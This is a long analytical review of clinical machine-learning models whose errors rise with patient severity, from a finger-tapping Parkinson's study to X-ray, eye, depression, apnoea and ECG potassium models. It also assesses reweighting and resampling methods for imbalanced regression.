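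Home videos can be blurry, badly lit or crowded with other people. Of the 489 videos, 104 were difficult for at least one neurologist to rate, because of the recording or because the participant did not follow the instructions. The researchers labelled these low-quality and the other 385 high-quality. The model's MAE was 0.578 on the low-quality videos and 0.581 on the high-quality ones (p = 0.95).

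This makes a large effect of visible video quality unlikely. If we treat the videos as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.1 points in either direction. Large errors may still be more common in poor videos. According to the paper, 10 of the 15 errors above 1.5 points came from high-quality videos, but there were far more of those videos. Such errors occurred in 2.6% of high-quality videos and 4.8% of low-quality ones. The absolute errors also varied more in the low-quality group. The mean squared error, calculated from the means and standard deviations, was about 0.59 in that group and 0.52 in the high-quality group. With only 15 large errors, these differences could be due to chance.

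The comparison is a weak test of feature noise because the tracking program had little difficulty with the videos that were hard for the neurologists. MediaPipe gives each frame a confidence score from 0 to 1 for the presence of a hand. The average was 0.967 in high-quality videos and 0.962 in low-quality ones. If the tracker measured both groups about equally well, one would expect similar errors even from a model that is sensitive to bad tracking.

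The researchers also degraded 86 high-quality videos on purpose and ran the tracker on each version.

| Version | Average tracking confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.031 |
| Slight blur | 0.958 | 0.033 |
| Substantial blur | 0.935 | 0.080 |
| Low added noise | 0.897 | 0.124 |
| High added noise | 0.784 | 0.170 |

All the changes except slight blur lowered tracking confidence significantly. Lower confidence could affect the features, because the software treats any frame with a confidence below 0.90 as having no visible hand. It then fills short gaps by interpolation and keeps only the longest continuous stretch. The paper reports only the effect on tracking confidence, not on the features or predicted scores, so the effect on severity error is unknown.

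A tracker can also have high confidence in a hand that it measures badly. *Interpretable and Granular Video-Based Quantification of Motor Characteristics* shows how this can happen with the angle that Islam and colleagues used. When the wrist, thumb and index finger nearly line up in the camera's view, the angle stays close to zero throughout the test, even though the person is tapping. Measuring the distance between the fingertips avoids this. In clinic recordings, a random forest scored 56% of videos correctly using distance and 51% using angle, although the confidence intervals overlap.

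Tremor is a more likely source of noise that increases with severity. It can make the angle jump, so the software misses taps or counts false ones. These errors would distort the measured period, frequency and width of the taps. Islam and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the disturbed hand tracking mentioned earlier, but they had no record of which participants had tremor. The quality comparison can't fill that gap, because a clear, well-lit video can show a hand with strong tremor. It also averages over all scores, and nine in ten videos are at 0, 1 or 2.

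### Errors by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis

The researchers compared the model's error between groups of participants. The p-value is the probability of a difference in error at least as large as the one observed if the model were equally accurate for both groups.

| Group | Videos | MAE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 267 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Women | 222 | 0.55 | |
| With Parkinson's | 333 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
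| Without Parkinson's | 156 | 0.59 | |
| White | 452 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Non-white | 37 | 0.65 | |

The correlation between error and age was −0.06 (p = 0.20). Participants were 18 to 86 years old, but only 28 of the 250 were under 50, so the result mostly applies to people aged 50 or over.

The paper concludes from these results that the model is equitable across sex, age and diagnosis. The p-values don't establish this, because a test can miss a real difference. A 95% confidence interval for the gap between men and women runs from about −0.03 to 0.13 points. The correct interval is probably wider, because most people contributed two videos.

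Islam and colleagues suggest that men had higher errors because their symptoms were more severe and the model had fewer severe examples to learn from. Men's scores did average 1.43, compared with 1.19 for women. But more severe scores mean a higher average error only if they replace scores that the model predicts well. Islam and colleagues list the number of videos at each score by sex:

| True score | Men | Women |
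|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 81 |
| 2 | 80 | 61 |
| 3 | 35 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

Men have more videos at scores 3 and 4, while women have more at score 0, where the estimated error is also high. If the model were equally accurate for men and women with the same score, both sexes would have an MAE of about 0.59, based on the estimated errors at each score. The gap between them would be less than 0.01, but the observed gap is 0.05. Even if errors for severe patients were much larger, at 1.2 points for score 3 and 2.0 for score 4, the difference in severity would produce a gap of only 0.02. The researchers' explanation therefore accounts for little of the observed gap, which may be due to chance anyway.

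The same calculation gives a different result for ethnicity. The paper suggests that the higher error for non-white participants could come from less data about them. But 17 of their 37 videos (46%) have a score of 0, compared with 20% for white participants. The difference in scores alone would give an MAE of about 0.64 for non-white participants and 0.59 for white ones. This would explain about 0.05 of the observed 0.08 gap, and it comes from mild cases rather than severe ones.

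Thirty-seven videos are not enough to show whether the model is fair. The confidence interval for the ethnicity gap runs from about −0.07 to 0.23 points, so the true error for non-white participants could be 40% higher than for white participants, or slightly lower. With groups of this size, the true gap would have to be about 0.21 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only 13 participants reported a non-white ethnicity, and they contributed at most 26 videos, so at least 11 of the 37 must come from people who did not state their ethnicity. Three participants were Black, too few to tell whether the hand tracking works equally well on darker skin.

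### What five severe videos can show

The five videos at score 4 come from at least three people, since each person contributed at most two. All five are home recordings of white participants, and four show men. In an earlier draft of the study, Islam and colleagues explained that people with such severe symptoms are hard to reach with a remote tool. They also merged the five videos with those at score 3, which would have hidden any failure at score 4.

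The 95% confidence interval for a model's success rate on such videos runs from 0% to 52% if it rates all five wrongly, and from 48% to 100% if it rates all five correctly. Both intervals assume five independent patients.

Miah, Al Hossain and colleagues trained a neural network on the same features. Their paper, *Multi-Class Parkinson’s Disease Detection Based on Finger Tapping Using Attention-Enhanced CNN–BiLSTM*, reports 93% accuracy overall and 100% at score 4. A typical test set of one-fifth of the videos would include about one at score 4, so a single correct prediction could produce that 100%. The paper doesn't state that the researchers kept each person's videos in the same set, so some people may have been in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the accuracy. This is a serious possibility because the original study, which tested only on new people, reported 51% accuracy.

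### Causes that the study proposed but did not test

The researchers did not show that scarcity caused the errors at scores 3 and 4, which would have required changing the number of severe videos and measuring the effect. The closest they came was trying SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of rare cases by blending the features of similar ones. They dropped it because the correlation fell from 0.656 to 0.642 and the MAE rose from 0.5802 to 0.5807.

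These overall figures can't show whether SMOTE helped severe patients. Of the 489 videos, 59 have scores of 3 or 4. If the MAE for those videos had fallen by 0.2 points, an increase of 0.03 in the MAE for the others would have cancelled the improvement. SMOTE also adds artificial examples, not new patients, so even if it failed, data from more real severe patients might still help.

Errors in the clinical ratings are another cause, which the study could not separate from the model's own errors. *Interpretable and Granular Video-Based Quantification of Motor Characteristics* tried to separate them for a different model by having a new assessor, who knew neither score, rate 27 videos where the prediction was more than one point from the clinical score. The new rating matched the model's in nine cases, matched the original in five, and fell between them in 13. Some apparent model errors were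 therefore probably rating errors. However, the researchers chose these videos because the two scores disagreed, so regression to the mean would bring many new ratings closer to the model's.

Other researchers could test some of these explanations with the data in the study's public repository, ROC-HCI's *finger-tapping-severity*. It contains the features, all five raters' separate ratings and a record of which videos they found difficult. Training the model on increasing shares of the data, as described earlier, would show whether more patients would reduce the error at score 3. Comparing the model with each neurologist separately would show how much the apparent bias at each score depends on the rater. Neither test could settle much about score 4, which has only five videos. Testing the effect of tremor would require new recordings with a tremor rating for each hand, because the study did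 not collect those ratings and privacy law prevents the researchers from sharing the original videos.

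## What published clinical models show when error is broken down by severity

Islam and colleagues did not publish the error at each finger-tapping score, but researchers in other specialties have reported their models' errors by severity band. In most of these studies, the errors, measured in the units of the scale, are largest for severe patients. In a few, the errors are as large or larger for the mildest patients, and in some of those datasets mild patients are the rare ones.

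### Severity scores from chest X-rays

Enshaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia and severity scoring*, trained a neural network to score lung damage on X-rays from 808 patients with COVID-19. Four radiologists scored every image by dividing the lungs into four zones and rating the extent of damage in each from 0 to 4 and its density from 0 to 3. Multiplying the two ratings for each zone and adding the results gives a total between 0 and 48. The network learned from the average of the four radiologists' totals.

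The predictions had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.35 points and a correlation of 0.93 with the radiologists' average. The MAE was 1.7 for scores up to 8, 2.5 for scores between 8 and 16, and 3.9 for scores above 16. Given the overall MAE, at most about 30% of the images could have scored above 16.

Shrinkage probably accounts for part of the increase. If the model is calibrated, a correlation of 0.93 means an R² of about 0.86. If the average score were 10, the earlier formula would give a prediction about 3 points too low for an image scored 31. In the paper's one severe example, the radiologists scored the image 31 and the model predicted 28.1.

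Disagreement between raters also matters more for severe images. Enshaei and colleagues left out each radiologist in turn and compared the predictions with the average of the other three. Depending on who was left out, the MAE ranged from 1.71 to 1.85 in the lowest band and from 3.50 to 4.37 in the highest. The scoring formula can produce this difference, because rating the extent one step too high adds 1 point in a zone with a density of 1 but 3 points in a zone with a density of 3.

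### Absolute and relative error

The paper describes the model's error as "proportionate across severity levels" because higher bands contain larger scores. If that were true, relative error (the error divided by the true score) would be about the same in every band. If the average scores in the three bands were 4, 12 and 24, relative error would fall as severity rises, from 43% to 21% to 16%. Dividing the MAE by the width of each band instead gives 21%, 32% and 12%, so the error is not proportionate by either calculation.

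Relative error is a sensible measure when the score is a count. The apnoea-hypopnoea index (AHI) is the number of times per hour of sleep that breathing stops or becomes shallow. An AHI below 5 is normal, and 30 or more is severe. A device that misses one event in five makes an error of 1 for a patient with an AHI of 5 and an error of 12 for a patient with an AHI of 60. The relative error is 20% for both patients, which reflects that the device works equally well for each. Relative error also suits questions about proportional change, such as whether treatment has halved the number of events.

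Absolute error matters more than percentage error when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off. An estimate that is 4 events per hour too low moves a patient with an AHI of 33 out of the severe category, but a patient at 60 stays in it. *Artificial neural network analysis of the oxygen saturation signal enables accurate diagnostics* reports absolute and percentage errors for a model that estimates AHI from blood oxygen. In its main test set of 198 recordings, the median error was 0.78 events per hour, or 15.0%. Patients the model put in the wrong severity category had a larger median absolute error, 1.10, but a smaller median percentage error, 12.2%. Healthy sleepers probably explain the contrast, since an estimate of 1 instead of 2 is a 50% error but does not change the severity category.

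Relative error is also undefined when the true score is 0, which at least three of the four radiologists gave to 15% of the X-rays. It also favours low predictions. Suppose similar-looking patients are equally likely to have a score of 10 or 40. Predicting 10 gives errors of 0% and 75%, averaging 37.5%, while predicting 40 gives errors of 300% and 0%, averaging 150%. A developer who chose between models by percentage error would therefore tend to pick one that underestimates severe patients' scores.

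How much a 4-point error in the X-ray score matters depends on how the score is used. The paper's scoring examples include a patient with a score of 10, who went home from the emergency department, and one with a score of 34, who died 23 days after testing positive. A 4-point error would still leave those two scores far apart. But if a hospital used a cutoff of 20 to decide who needed closer monitoring, it could miss a patient whose score of 22 was underestimated by 4 points.

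### Visual fields from eye scans

How much error increases with severity varies widely between models, even for the same disease. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Humphrey 24-2 Visual Field Prediction*, Firat, Tuncer Firat and colleagues (2026) used retinal scans, photographs and measurements of the optic nerve to estimate how sensitive the eye is to light at 52 points of the visual field. The MAE was 2.63 dB in eyes with early visual field loss, 2.79 in mild loss, 5.45 in moderate loss and 10.13 in severe loss.

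Only 22 of the 169 test eyes (13%) were in the severe group. The simplest version of the model had an overall error of about 4 dB. If the version with the severity breakdown had a similar overall error, the severe eyes produced about a third of the total error. At the points with the poorest sensitivity, predictions were closer to the average than the measured values were, so they understated the damage. Firat and colleagues suggest that measurement floors and more variable test results in advanced disease may contribute, but they did not separate the two effects.

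Koyama and colleagues, whose network used three-dimensional scans of the macula, found a much weaker relationship, with a rank correlation of only 0.19 between worse mean deviation and larger error. Errors were largest in moderate to advanced glaucoma and slightly smaller in the most advanced eyes, where they were 3.0 to 4.1 dB depending on the measure.

Greater overall accuracy may explain much of this. The correlation between estimated and true mean deviation was 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of 0.83. At that R², the shrinkage formula gives an underestimate of 2.6 dB for an eye 15 dB worse than average. At an R² of 0.6, roughly what Kim and colleagues achieved from thickness measurements, the underestimate would be 6 dB. The dip at the most severe end also fits the theory, because a nearly blind eye can be mistaken only for a healthier one, just as grade 4 in the earlier finger-tapping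 example could be confused only with lower grades.

The model predicted small, deep defects poorly in mildly affected eyes whose visual fields were otherwise healthy. A severely damaged point is an extreme value even when the patient's overall score is mild, so grouping errors by overall score hides the error at that point.

### Depression scores and response to psychotherapy

A model can make larger errors at high scores without consistently underestimating them. *Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum classification and severity estimation using eye tracking* (Chen and Huang, 2026) used models to estimate scores on the HAMD-17, a 17-item depression scale, from eye movements, facial behaviour and transcribed speech. The 186 participants formed three equal groups: people without depression (median score 2), people with symptoms too mild for a diagnosis (median 10), and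 people with major depression (median 19).

The researchers fitted a line to the predicted and true scores and found a slope close to 1, which they interpreted as limited systematic bias. But the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain 95% of individual results, widened at high scores. The slope describes only the average trend, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave it unchanged.

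Chen and Huang attribute the wider interval to more varied illness and fewer participants at high scores. The scores were unevenly spread even though the groups were equal in size. Half of the people with major depression scored between 18 and 21, so scores well above 21 must have been rare.

As with the gait videos, the meaning of the slope depends on whether the published line predicts true scores from the model's output or the reverse. If it predicts true scores, a slope of 1 is compatible with ordinary shrinkage. A simple linear model reached an R² of 0.84 on the same data, and at that R², predictions for patients with a score of 25 would be about 2 points too low on average.

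*Predictors for improvement in personality functioning during outpatient psychotherapy* (Dönnhoff, Kindermann and colleagues, 2024) presents a model whose predictions shrink much more strongly toward the average. It predicted how much outpatients would improve on a questionnaire about how they manage their emotions and relationships. The average improvement was 0.24 points, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The model overestimated improvement in patients who had stayed the same or got worse, and underestimated it in those who had improved most.

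The median correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.39, so R² was about 0.15. A calibrated model with that R² makes predictions only 15% as far from the mean as each patient's actual improvement. It would predict 0.38 for someone who improved by 1.20, and 0.10 for someone who got worse by 0.72. The errors are the same size in opposite directions because the two patients are two standard deviations above and below the mean.

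These predictions contained little information about individuals. The MAE on the 130 test patients was 0.42, whereas predicting the average for everyone would give about 0.38 if improvement is normally distributed. In addition, 42% of the improvement scores in the training set were missing, and the researchers filled them in with statistical estimates.

### Datasets in which mild patients have large errors

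In *Assessing the severity of positive valence symptoms in initial psychiatric evaluation records*, Dai and Jonnagaddala (2018) graded symptoms such as mania and substance abuse from doctors' notes. They used classification models with four classes, but measured error as the number of steps between the predicted and true class. The table shows the best model's results on 216 test records. The last column divides each mean absolute error (MAE) by the largest error possible for that class, as the paper's normalised score does.

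| True class | Training records | MAE in steps | Largest possible error | MAE as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 61 | 0.68 | 3 | 23% |
| Mild | 166 | 0.34 | 2 | 17% |
| Moderate | 110 | 0.50 | 2 | 25% |
| Severe | 96 | 0.64 | 3 | 21% |

The MAE rises as the number of training records falls, and the rarest class, "absent" (no symptoms), has the highest error. Scarcity may not explain this pattern, because the two end classes are also furthest from the middle of the scale. The gap between "absent" and "severe" is small enough to be due to chance, and two of the other algorithms had a lower error for "absent" than for "severe". The notes were also misleading. Dai and Jonnagaddala found that most patients in the misclassified "absent" records had pronounced anxiety or depression, which the grading did not count. After normalisation, the moderate class has the highest error, so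 which patients appear worst served depends on the measure used.

Sleep apnoea models show a similar reversal. *An LSTM Network for Apnea and Hypopnea Episodes Detection in Respiratory Signals* used recordings from a large study in which only 15.1% of cases were normal or mild. The model tended to overestimate severity in these patients, and the paper suggests their small number as a cause. But mild patients in such a dataset are also far below the mean, so shrinkage alone would raise their predictions. *Obstructive sleep apnea event detection using explainable deep learning models* reports R² values of 0.62 to 0.65 and overestimates at every severity level except severe.

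A near-zero average error can hide large errors in severe cases. In *Apnea-hypopnea index estimation using overnight chest-wall accelerometry*, a motion sensor on the chest estimated AHI for 207 recordings with an average signed error of −0.07. The errors varied least below an AHI of 5 and varied more as severity increased. Across all patients, 95% of errors should fall within about 14.5 events per hour in either direction.

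Examining individual failures can reveal specific causes. *Wearable monitoring of sleep-disordered breathing* examined three patients with severe apnoea whom a wrist sensor had classed as normal. One had slept for three hours, but the software counted seven. Even if the sensor had detected every event, dividing by seven hours instead of three would have reduced an AHI of 33 to 14. Almost all of another patient's events were partial reductions in breathing, which human scorers often disagree about. Adding more patients with severe apnoea to the training data would not correct the first error and might not correct the second.

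### The studies side by side

The units differ, so the errors can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Predicted quantity | Test cases | Severe cases | Error, mildest to most severe band | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enshaei and colleagues | X-ray score, 0 to 48 | 808 images | At most about 30% | 1.7, 2.5, 3.9 points | MAE only |
| Kim and colleagues | Mean deviation | 36 eyes | 11% | 1.76, 2.05, 2.17, 3.58 dB | MAE only |
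| Firat and colleagues | Sensitivity at 52 points | 169 eyes | 13% | 2.63, 2.79, 5.45, 10.13 dB | Damage underestimated at the worst points |
| Dai and Jonnagaddala | Psychiatric severity class | 216 records | 25% | 0.68, 0.34, 0.50, 0.64 steps | Severe cases can only be underestimated |
| Chen and Huang | HAMD-17 score | Five test sets of 28 people | 33% by design | Spread widens at high scores | Slope near 1 |
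| Dönnhoff and colleagues | Improvement in therapy | 130 patients | No severity bands | No figures by band | Too high for poor responders, too low for good ones |

In the first three rows, the error in the severe band is two to four times the error in the mildest band. For the gait videos discussed earlier, the ratio is just under two. The model by Firat and colleagues has the highest ratio, but it is uncertain whether it is worse for severe eyes than the model by Kim and colleagues. Both models predicted mean deviation, with severe-band errors of 6.81 dB for Firat and 3.58 dB for Kim. The Kim figure is based on only four severe eyes, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 8 dB.

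### Detecting severe disease is easier than measuring it

The X-ray study also trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia and normal images. The network identified 61% of COVID-19 cases in the lowest severity band, 74% in the middle band and 91% in the highest. The radiologists' consensus also improved with severity, from 22% to 60% and then 74%. However, the error in the severity score more than doubled across the same three bands, so the exact amount of damage can still be hard to judge even when extensive damage makes the disease easier to recognise.

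A model can badly underestimate severe patients' scores and still detect those patients. In the earlier worked example, with a mean of 20 and an R² of 0.5, patients with a true score of 45 received an average prediction of 32.5, with a standard deviation of 5. A clinic that follows up everyone with a prediction above 25 will find 93% of these patients, because their average prediction is well above the cut-off despite being 12.5 points too low. It will find only half of the patients with a true score of 30, because their average prediction is 25, even though that is only 5 points too low.

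Studies often measure detection with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. In *Detection of sleep apnea using smartphone-embedded inertial measurement unit*, the AUC for severe apnoea was between 0.96 and 1.00 in the test groups for three devices. Grading severity among people who are already ill is harder. *Estimating visual field loss from monoscopic optic disc photography using deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.95 for separating eyes with visual field loss from healthy eyes, but 0.81 for separating early glaucoma from moderate or severe glaucoma.

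Accuracy by category can make severe patients look like the easiest group. A model in *An audio-semantic multimodal model for automatic obstructive sleep Apnea-Hypopnea Syndrome classification* graded apnoea from snoring sounds and was right for 7 of 14 normal sleepers, 9 of 18 mild cases, 4 of 6 moderate cases and 9 of 12 severe ones. These differences could easily be due to chance. The severe category also has no upper limit, so an estimate of 35 for a patient with an AHI of 70 counts as correct.

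Detection may be enough for deciding whom to refer, but not for monitoring treatment. If the model in the worked example responds to changes within a patient as it does to differences between patients, an improvement from 45 to 35 would lower the prediction by only 5 points, and a doctor could mistake a good response for a weak one.

### Why these tables can't identify the cause

In most of these datasets, severe patients are at once rare, far from the mean and harder to measure, and any of these could make error rise with severity. The papers give different explanations, including few examples, varied illness and measurement floors, and no study changed one factor while holding the others constant.

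The choice of severity bands adds uncertainty. Firat and colleagues used existing clinical categories but added the analysis after the main study. The top band in the X-ray study covers two-thirds of the scale, so its MAE depends heavily on whether its patients score nearer 17 or 40. Many papers report only an overall error, and those that publish a breakdown may not be typical.

An intensive care study shows that ordinary shrinkage does not always explain a model's errors in high-risk patients. In *Developing well-calibrated illness severity scores for decision support in the critically ill*, Cosgriff, Celi and colleagues (2019) predicted each patient's probability of death, not a severity score. Among 33,779 test patients, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.99, but the predictions became less reliable as the predicted risk increased. Shrinkage produces no bias when patients are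 grouped by predicted risk, so this model had a fault that the best possible model would not have. The researchers suspected that it was too rigid, because it gave each measurement the same weight in every patient. A second model fitted only to high-risk patients improved the match between predicted and actual deaths.

To separate the effect of a case's rarity from the effect of its distance from the mean, researchers need datasets in which patients far from the mean are common. The depression study comes close, with 62 people at each end of the severity range and 62 in the middle. If Chen and Huang published the MAE and signed bias for each group, readers could see whether the model still made larger errors for people with major depression when their group was as large as each of the others.

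## Benchmark experiments on reweighting and resampling

Developers can make severe cases count for more in training without recruiting more patients. Some methods give extra weight to errors on rare scores, and others repeat or remove training cases or create synthetic ones. In benchmark tests, most of these methods reduce errors on rare scores but often increase errors on common ones.

### Inverse-frequency weights

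The simplest reweighting method splits the severity scale into bins and divides each patient's error by the number of training patients in the same bin. If 950 patients are mild and 50 are severe, each severe patient gets 19 times the weight of a mild one, so the two groups have equal total weight. A gentler version divides by the square root of the count, which lowers the ratio from 19 to about 4.

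Giving severe patients 19 times the weight has the same effect on training as including 19 times as many of them. This is because training minimises the total error across scores, with the error at each score multiplied by the share of patients who have that score and by their weight. With inverse-frequency weights, the best prediction is therefore the average true score of similar-looking patients in an imaginary population where every score is equally common.

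In the invented finger-tapping example with skewed grades, these weights raise the best prediction for a video that looks like a grade 2 from 1.1 to 2. The average underestimate at grade 4 falls only from 1.4 points to 1.0, because reweighting doesn't make the videos less ambiguous.

Weights also add no information about severe patients. A standard approximation for the effective number of patients is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 950 mild and 50 severe patients, this gives 190, so the weighted estimates are about as noisy as if the dataset had 190 patients instead of 1,000. Ren and colleagues fitted straight lines to simulated data. Reweighting brought the fitted line closer to the true one, but the fitted line's error grew as the training scores became more skewed.

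### Label distribution smoothing

A model can learn about one score from patients with similar scores, and counting patients bin by bin doesn't account for this. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* compared two image datasets with the same skewed mix of labels, one with 100 categories and one with ages from 0 to 99. The correlation between a label's test error and its number of training images was −0.76 for the categories but only −0.47 for the ages.

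Label distribution smoothing (LDS) replaces each bin's count with a weighted average of the counts around it, then weights each example by the inverse of its bin's smoothed count. For the ages, smoothing strengthened the correlation between a bin's count and its error to −0.83.

In the invented example below, each smoothed count is half the bin's own count plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Score 10 has 90 patients and score 16 has none. The last two columns give the weight of one patient relative to a patient at score 12.

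| Score | Patients | Smoothed count | Inverse-frequency weight | LDS weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 45 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 70 | 45 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 13 | 30 | 35 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 2 | 3.5 | 35 | 12.9 |

Scores 11 and 14 have ten patients each, so they get the same inverse-frequency weight. After smoothing, a patient at 14 has about 3.5 times the weight of one at 11, because many patients have scores next to 11. Smoothing also limits the influence of the two patients at 15. The smoothed weights correspond to a population whose scores are spread more evenly than in the training data, but not uniformly.

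### Feature distribution smoothing

Feature distribution smoothing (FDS) adjusts the features that a neural network computes in its last layer before the prediction. The same 2021 paper introduced it after finding that a model's average features for children under seven were unexpectedly similar to those for 30-year-olds, the age group with the most images. FDS works in four steps:

1. Group the training patients by true score, and calculate the mean and covariance of the features in each bin.
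2. Average these figures with those of neighbouring bins.
3. Shift and rescale each patient's features so that the bin has the smoothed mean and covariance.
4. Make the prediction from the adjusted features and update the network as usual.

Suppose a feature averages 3 in a sparse bin, with averages of 5 and 7 in the two neighboring bins. With the weights from the LDS example, the smoothed mean is 4.5, so the feature rises by 1.5 for patients in the sparse bin. This adjustment requires the true score, so it happens only during training. FDS does not change the weight of any error, so the model is still fitted to the patient mix in the training data. Developers can combine FDS with inverse-frequency weights.

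### Balanced MSE

Balanced MSE changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ren and colleagues start from a model that is correct for a population with evenly spread scores. They use Bayes' rule to convert its predictions to the training population, and compare the converted predictions with the training scores. Apart from a constant, the loss for one patient is

loss = (true score − prediction)² / (2σ²) + log D(prediction)

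Here σ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise, and D is the density of training scores around the prediction, smoothed to account for that noise. The second term is larger near common scores, so training moves ambiguous predictions away from them. If the training scores are evenly spread, D is constant and the formula reduces to ordinary squared error. One version estimates D from the scores in the current batch, the small group of patients used for one update of the model.

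For normally distributed scores and noise, and with the right value of σ, the prediction that minimises this loss is

prediction = mean + (m(x) − mean) / R²

where m(x) is the ordinary best prediction. With an R² of 0.5, this doubles each prediction's distance from the mean. As in the earlier worked example, that removes the average underestimate for severe patients but increases the overall error. Inverse-frequency weights aim for the same prediction. On a scale with fixed ends, neither method removes all the bias, as the finger-tapping example showed.

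### Dist Loss

Dist Loss, by Nie and colleagues, penalises a model whose predictions have a different distribution from the training scores. Suppose half of the training patients score 1, a third score 2 and a sixth score 4. For a batch of six patients, this distribution implies the scores 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. The method sorts the model's six predictions, for example 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4, and compares them with these scores position by position. The largest gap is between 2.4 and 4, so training raises the highest prediction most.

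The loss also includes each patient's own error, because the patient with the highest prediction may not have the highest true score. If the predictions became as spread out as the true scores but kept their ranking, the slope of predicted on true scores would rise from R² to √R² under joint normality. At an R² of 0.5, a patient with a true score of 45 would get an average prediction of 37.7 instead of 32.5. In their experiments, Nie and colleagues also weighted the differences by inverse frequency, which pushes the predictions further towards rare values.

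### Synthetic cases

Oversampling adds copies of rare cases to the training data. SMOTE, the blending method that Islam and colleagues tried, was designed for classification, and SMOTER adapts it to regression. After the developer decides which scores are rare, SMOTER picks a patient with a rare score, selects another from the rare patients with the most similar features, and creates a new case at a random point between the two. Suppose one patient taps twice a second and scores 3, and another taps once a second and scores 4. A case 40% of the way from the first to the second taps 1.6 times a second and scores 3.4. SMOGN also creates some cases by adding random noise. Both SMOTER and SMOGN usually remove some common cases as well.

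Blending works best when the features are a short list of measurements, because the average of two photographs or two heart tracings may not resemble one from any real patient. In *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, the blending methods SMOTER and SMOGN lowered the few-shot error for age on one set of photographs from 13.7 years to 12.3 and 12.1, respectively, but raised the overall error from 7.8 to 8.2 and 8.3. On a text-similarity task, they increased both errors.

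Results vary with the dataset, model type and error measure, according to *Imbalanced Regression Pipeline Recommendation*. *Local Distribution-Based Adaptive Oversampling for Imbalanced Regression* criticises existing methods for relying on arbitrary thresholds between rare and common scores. Selectively removing common cases can work better than generating synthetic rare ones. Aleksic and García-Remesal (2026) report in *A Selective Under-Sampling (SUS) Method for Imbalanced Regression (Abstract Reprint)* that their method typically outperformed SMOGN when the model was a neural network.

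Developers need to separate the test patients before they create synthetic cases, because otherwise a training case may be a blend that includes a test patient. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* demonstrated this problem for classification, using random data that no model can predict. Models scored an area under the curve of about 0.5, the level of guessing, when the researchers applied SMOTE correctly, and much higher when they applied it before splitting the data.

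### What each method aims for

| Method | What it changes | Patient mix or outcome it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-frequency weights | Weight of each error | Evenly spread scores |
| Label distribution smoothing | Weight of each error, from smoothed counts | Flatter scores than in the training data |
| Feature distribution smoothing | The network's internal features | Same mix as the training data |
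| Balanced MSE | Loss formula | Evenly spread scores |
| Dist Loss | Adds a penalty to the loss | Predictions as spread out as the training scores |
| SMOTER and SMOGN | Training cases | More rare scores, some from invented patients |

Benchmarks usually test reweighting and resampling on a balanced test set, in which rare scores are about as common as typical ones. This favours both methods, because they optimise the model for a hypothetical population that resembles the test set.

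In the finger-tapping example, which model has the lower error depends on the mix of grades in the test set. One model learned from the original, skewed mix and the other from an even mix, which is also what ideal reweighting would produce. The rebalanced model has the lower MAE on a test set with equal numbers at each grade (0.80 compared with 0.88), but the higher MAE among patients with the original mix (0.82 compared with 0.67). A balanced test set is still useful for checking whether predictions for severe patients have improved, but its overall error does not indicate how the model would perform in an ordinary clinic.

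### Potassium from electrocardiograms

In the largest clinical test of these methods, Nie and colleagues trained a neural network on 365,549 pairs of single-lead ECGs and blood potassium values and tested it on a balanced set of 5,098. They defined the three regions differently from most benchmarks. The many-shot region covers values at least half as frequent as the most common one, and the few-shot region covers values less than 15% as frequent.

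The table shows the MAE in mmol/l.

| Method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.274 | 0.685 | 1.771 | 1.235 |
| Feature distribution smoothing | 0.317 | 0.681 | 1.737 | 1.223 |
| Label distribution smoothing | 0.368 | 0.638 | 1.510 | 1.092 |
| Balanced MSE | 0.606 | 0.727 | 1.417 | 1.106 |
| Dist Loss | 0.606 | 0.674 | 1.329 | 1.044 |

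Dist Loss reduced the few-shot error by a quarter but more than doubled the error on common values. The paper says the improvement came "without compromising overall error rates", but this is true only on the balanced test set, where about 59% of cases are in the few-shot region, judging by the regional errors.

In a hospital, few-shot patients would make up a much smaller share than in the test set. If potassium followed a bell curve, about 5% of patients would be in the few-shot region, 19% in the medium-shot region and 76% in the many-shot region. Weighting the published errors by these proportions gives an overall MAE of 0.43 without correction, 0.48 with LDS, 0.67 with Balanced MSE and 0.66 with Dist Loss. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the published one. The figures are rough, partly because real few-shot patients would usually have less extreme values than those in the test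 set.

The remaining error is also large for clinical use. An error of 1.33 is two-thirds of the width of the normal range (3.5 to 5.5). If the model underestimated a potassium of 6.5 by that much, it would predict 5.2, which looks normal. The error of 0.61 on common values can cause false alarms, for example if the model predicts 5.6 for a patient whose potassium is 5.0.

These results suggest that the scarcity of abnormal values explains some of the error but not most of it. Rebalancing changes the mix of patients the model is fitted to, but three-quarters of the few-shot error remained. Nie and colleagues point out that a single-lead ECG contains limited information about potassium. More real patients with abnormal potassium might still reduce the error further, since reweighting adds no new patients to the data.

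Some of the improvement may have come from the type of loss. The uncorrected model minimised absolute error, whereas Balanced MSE and the main version of Dist Loss use squared error. Absolute error leads a model to predict the median, which can be further from the severe cases than the mean. When Nie and colleagues used absolute error in Dist Loss, the few-shot MAE rose from 1.329 to 1.467 and the many-shot MAE fell from 0.606 to 0.458. They did not report results for an uncorrected model trained on squared error, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing the loss type alone.

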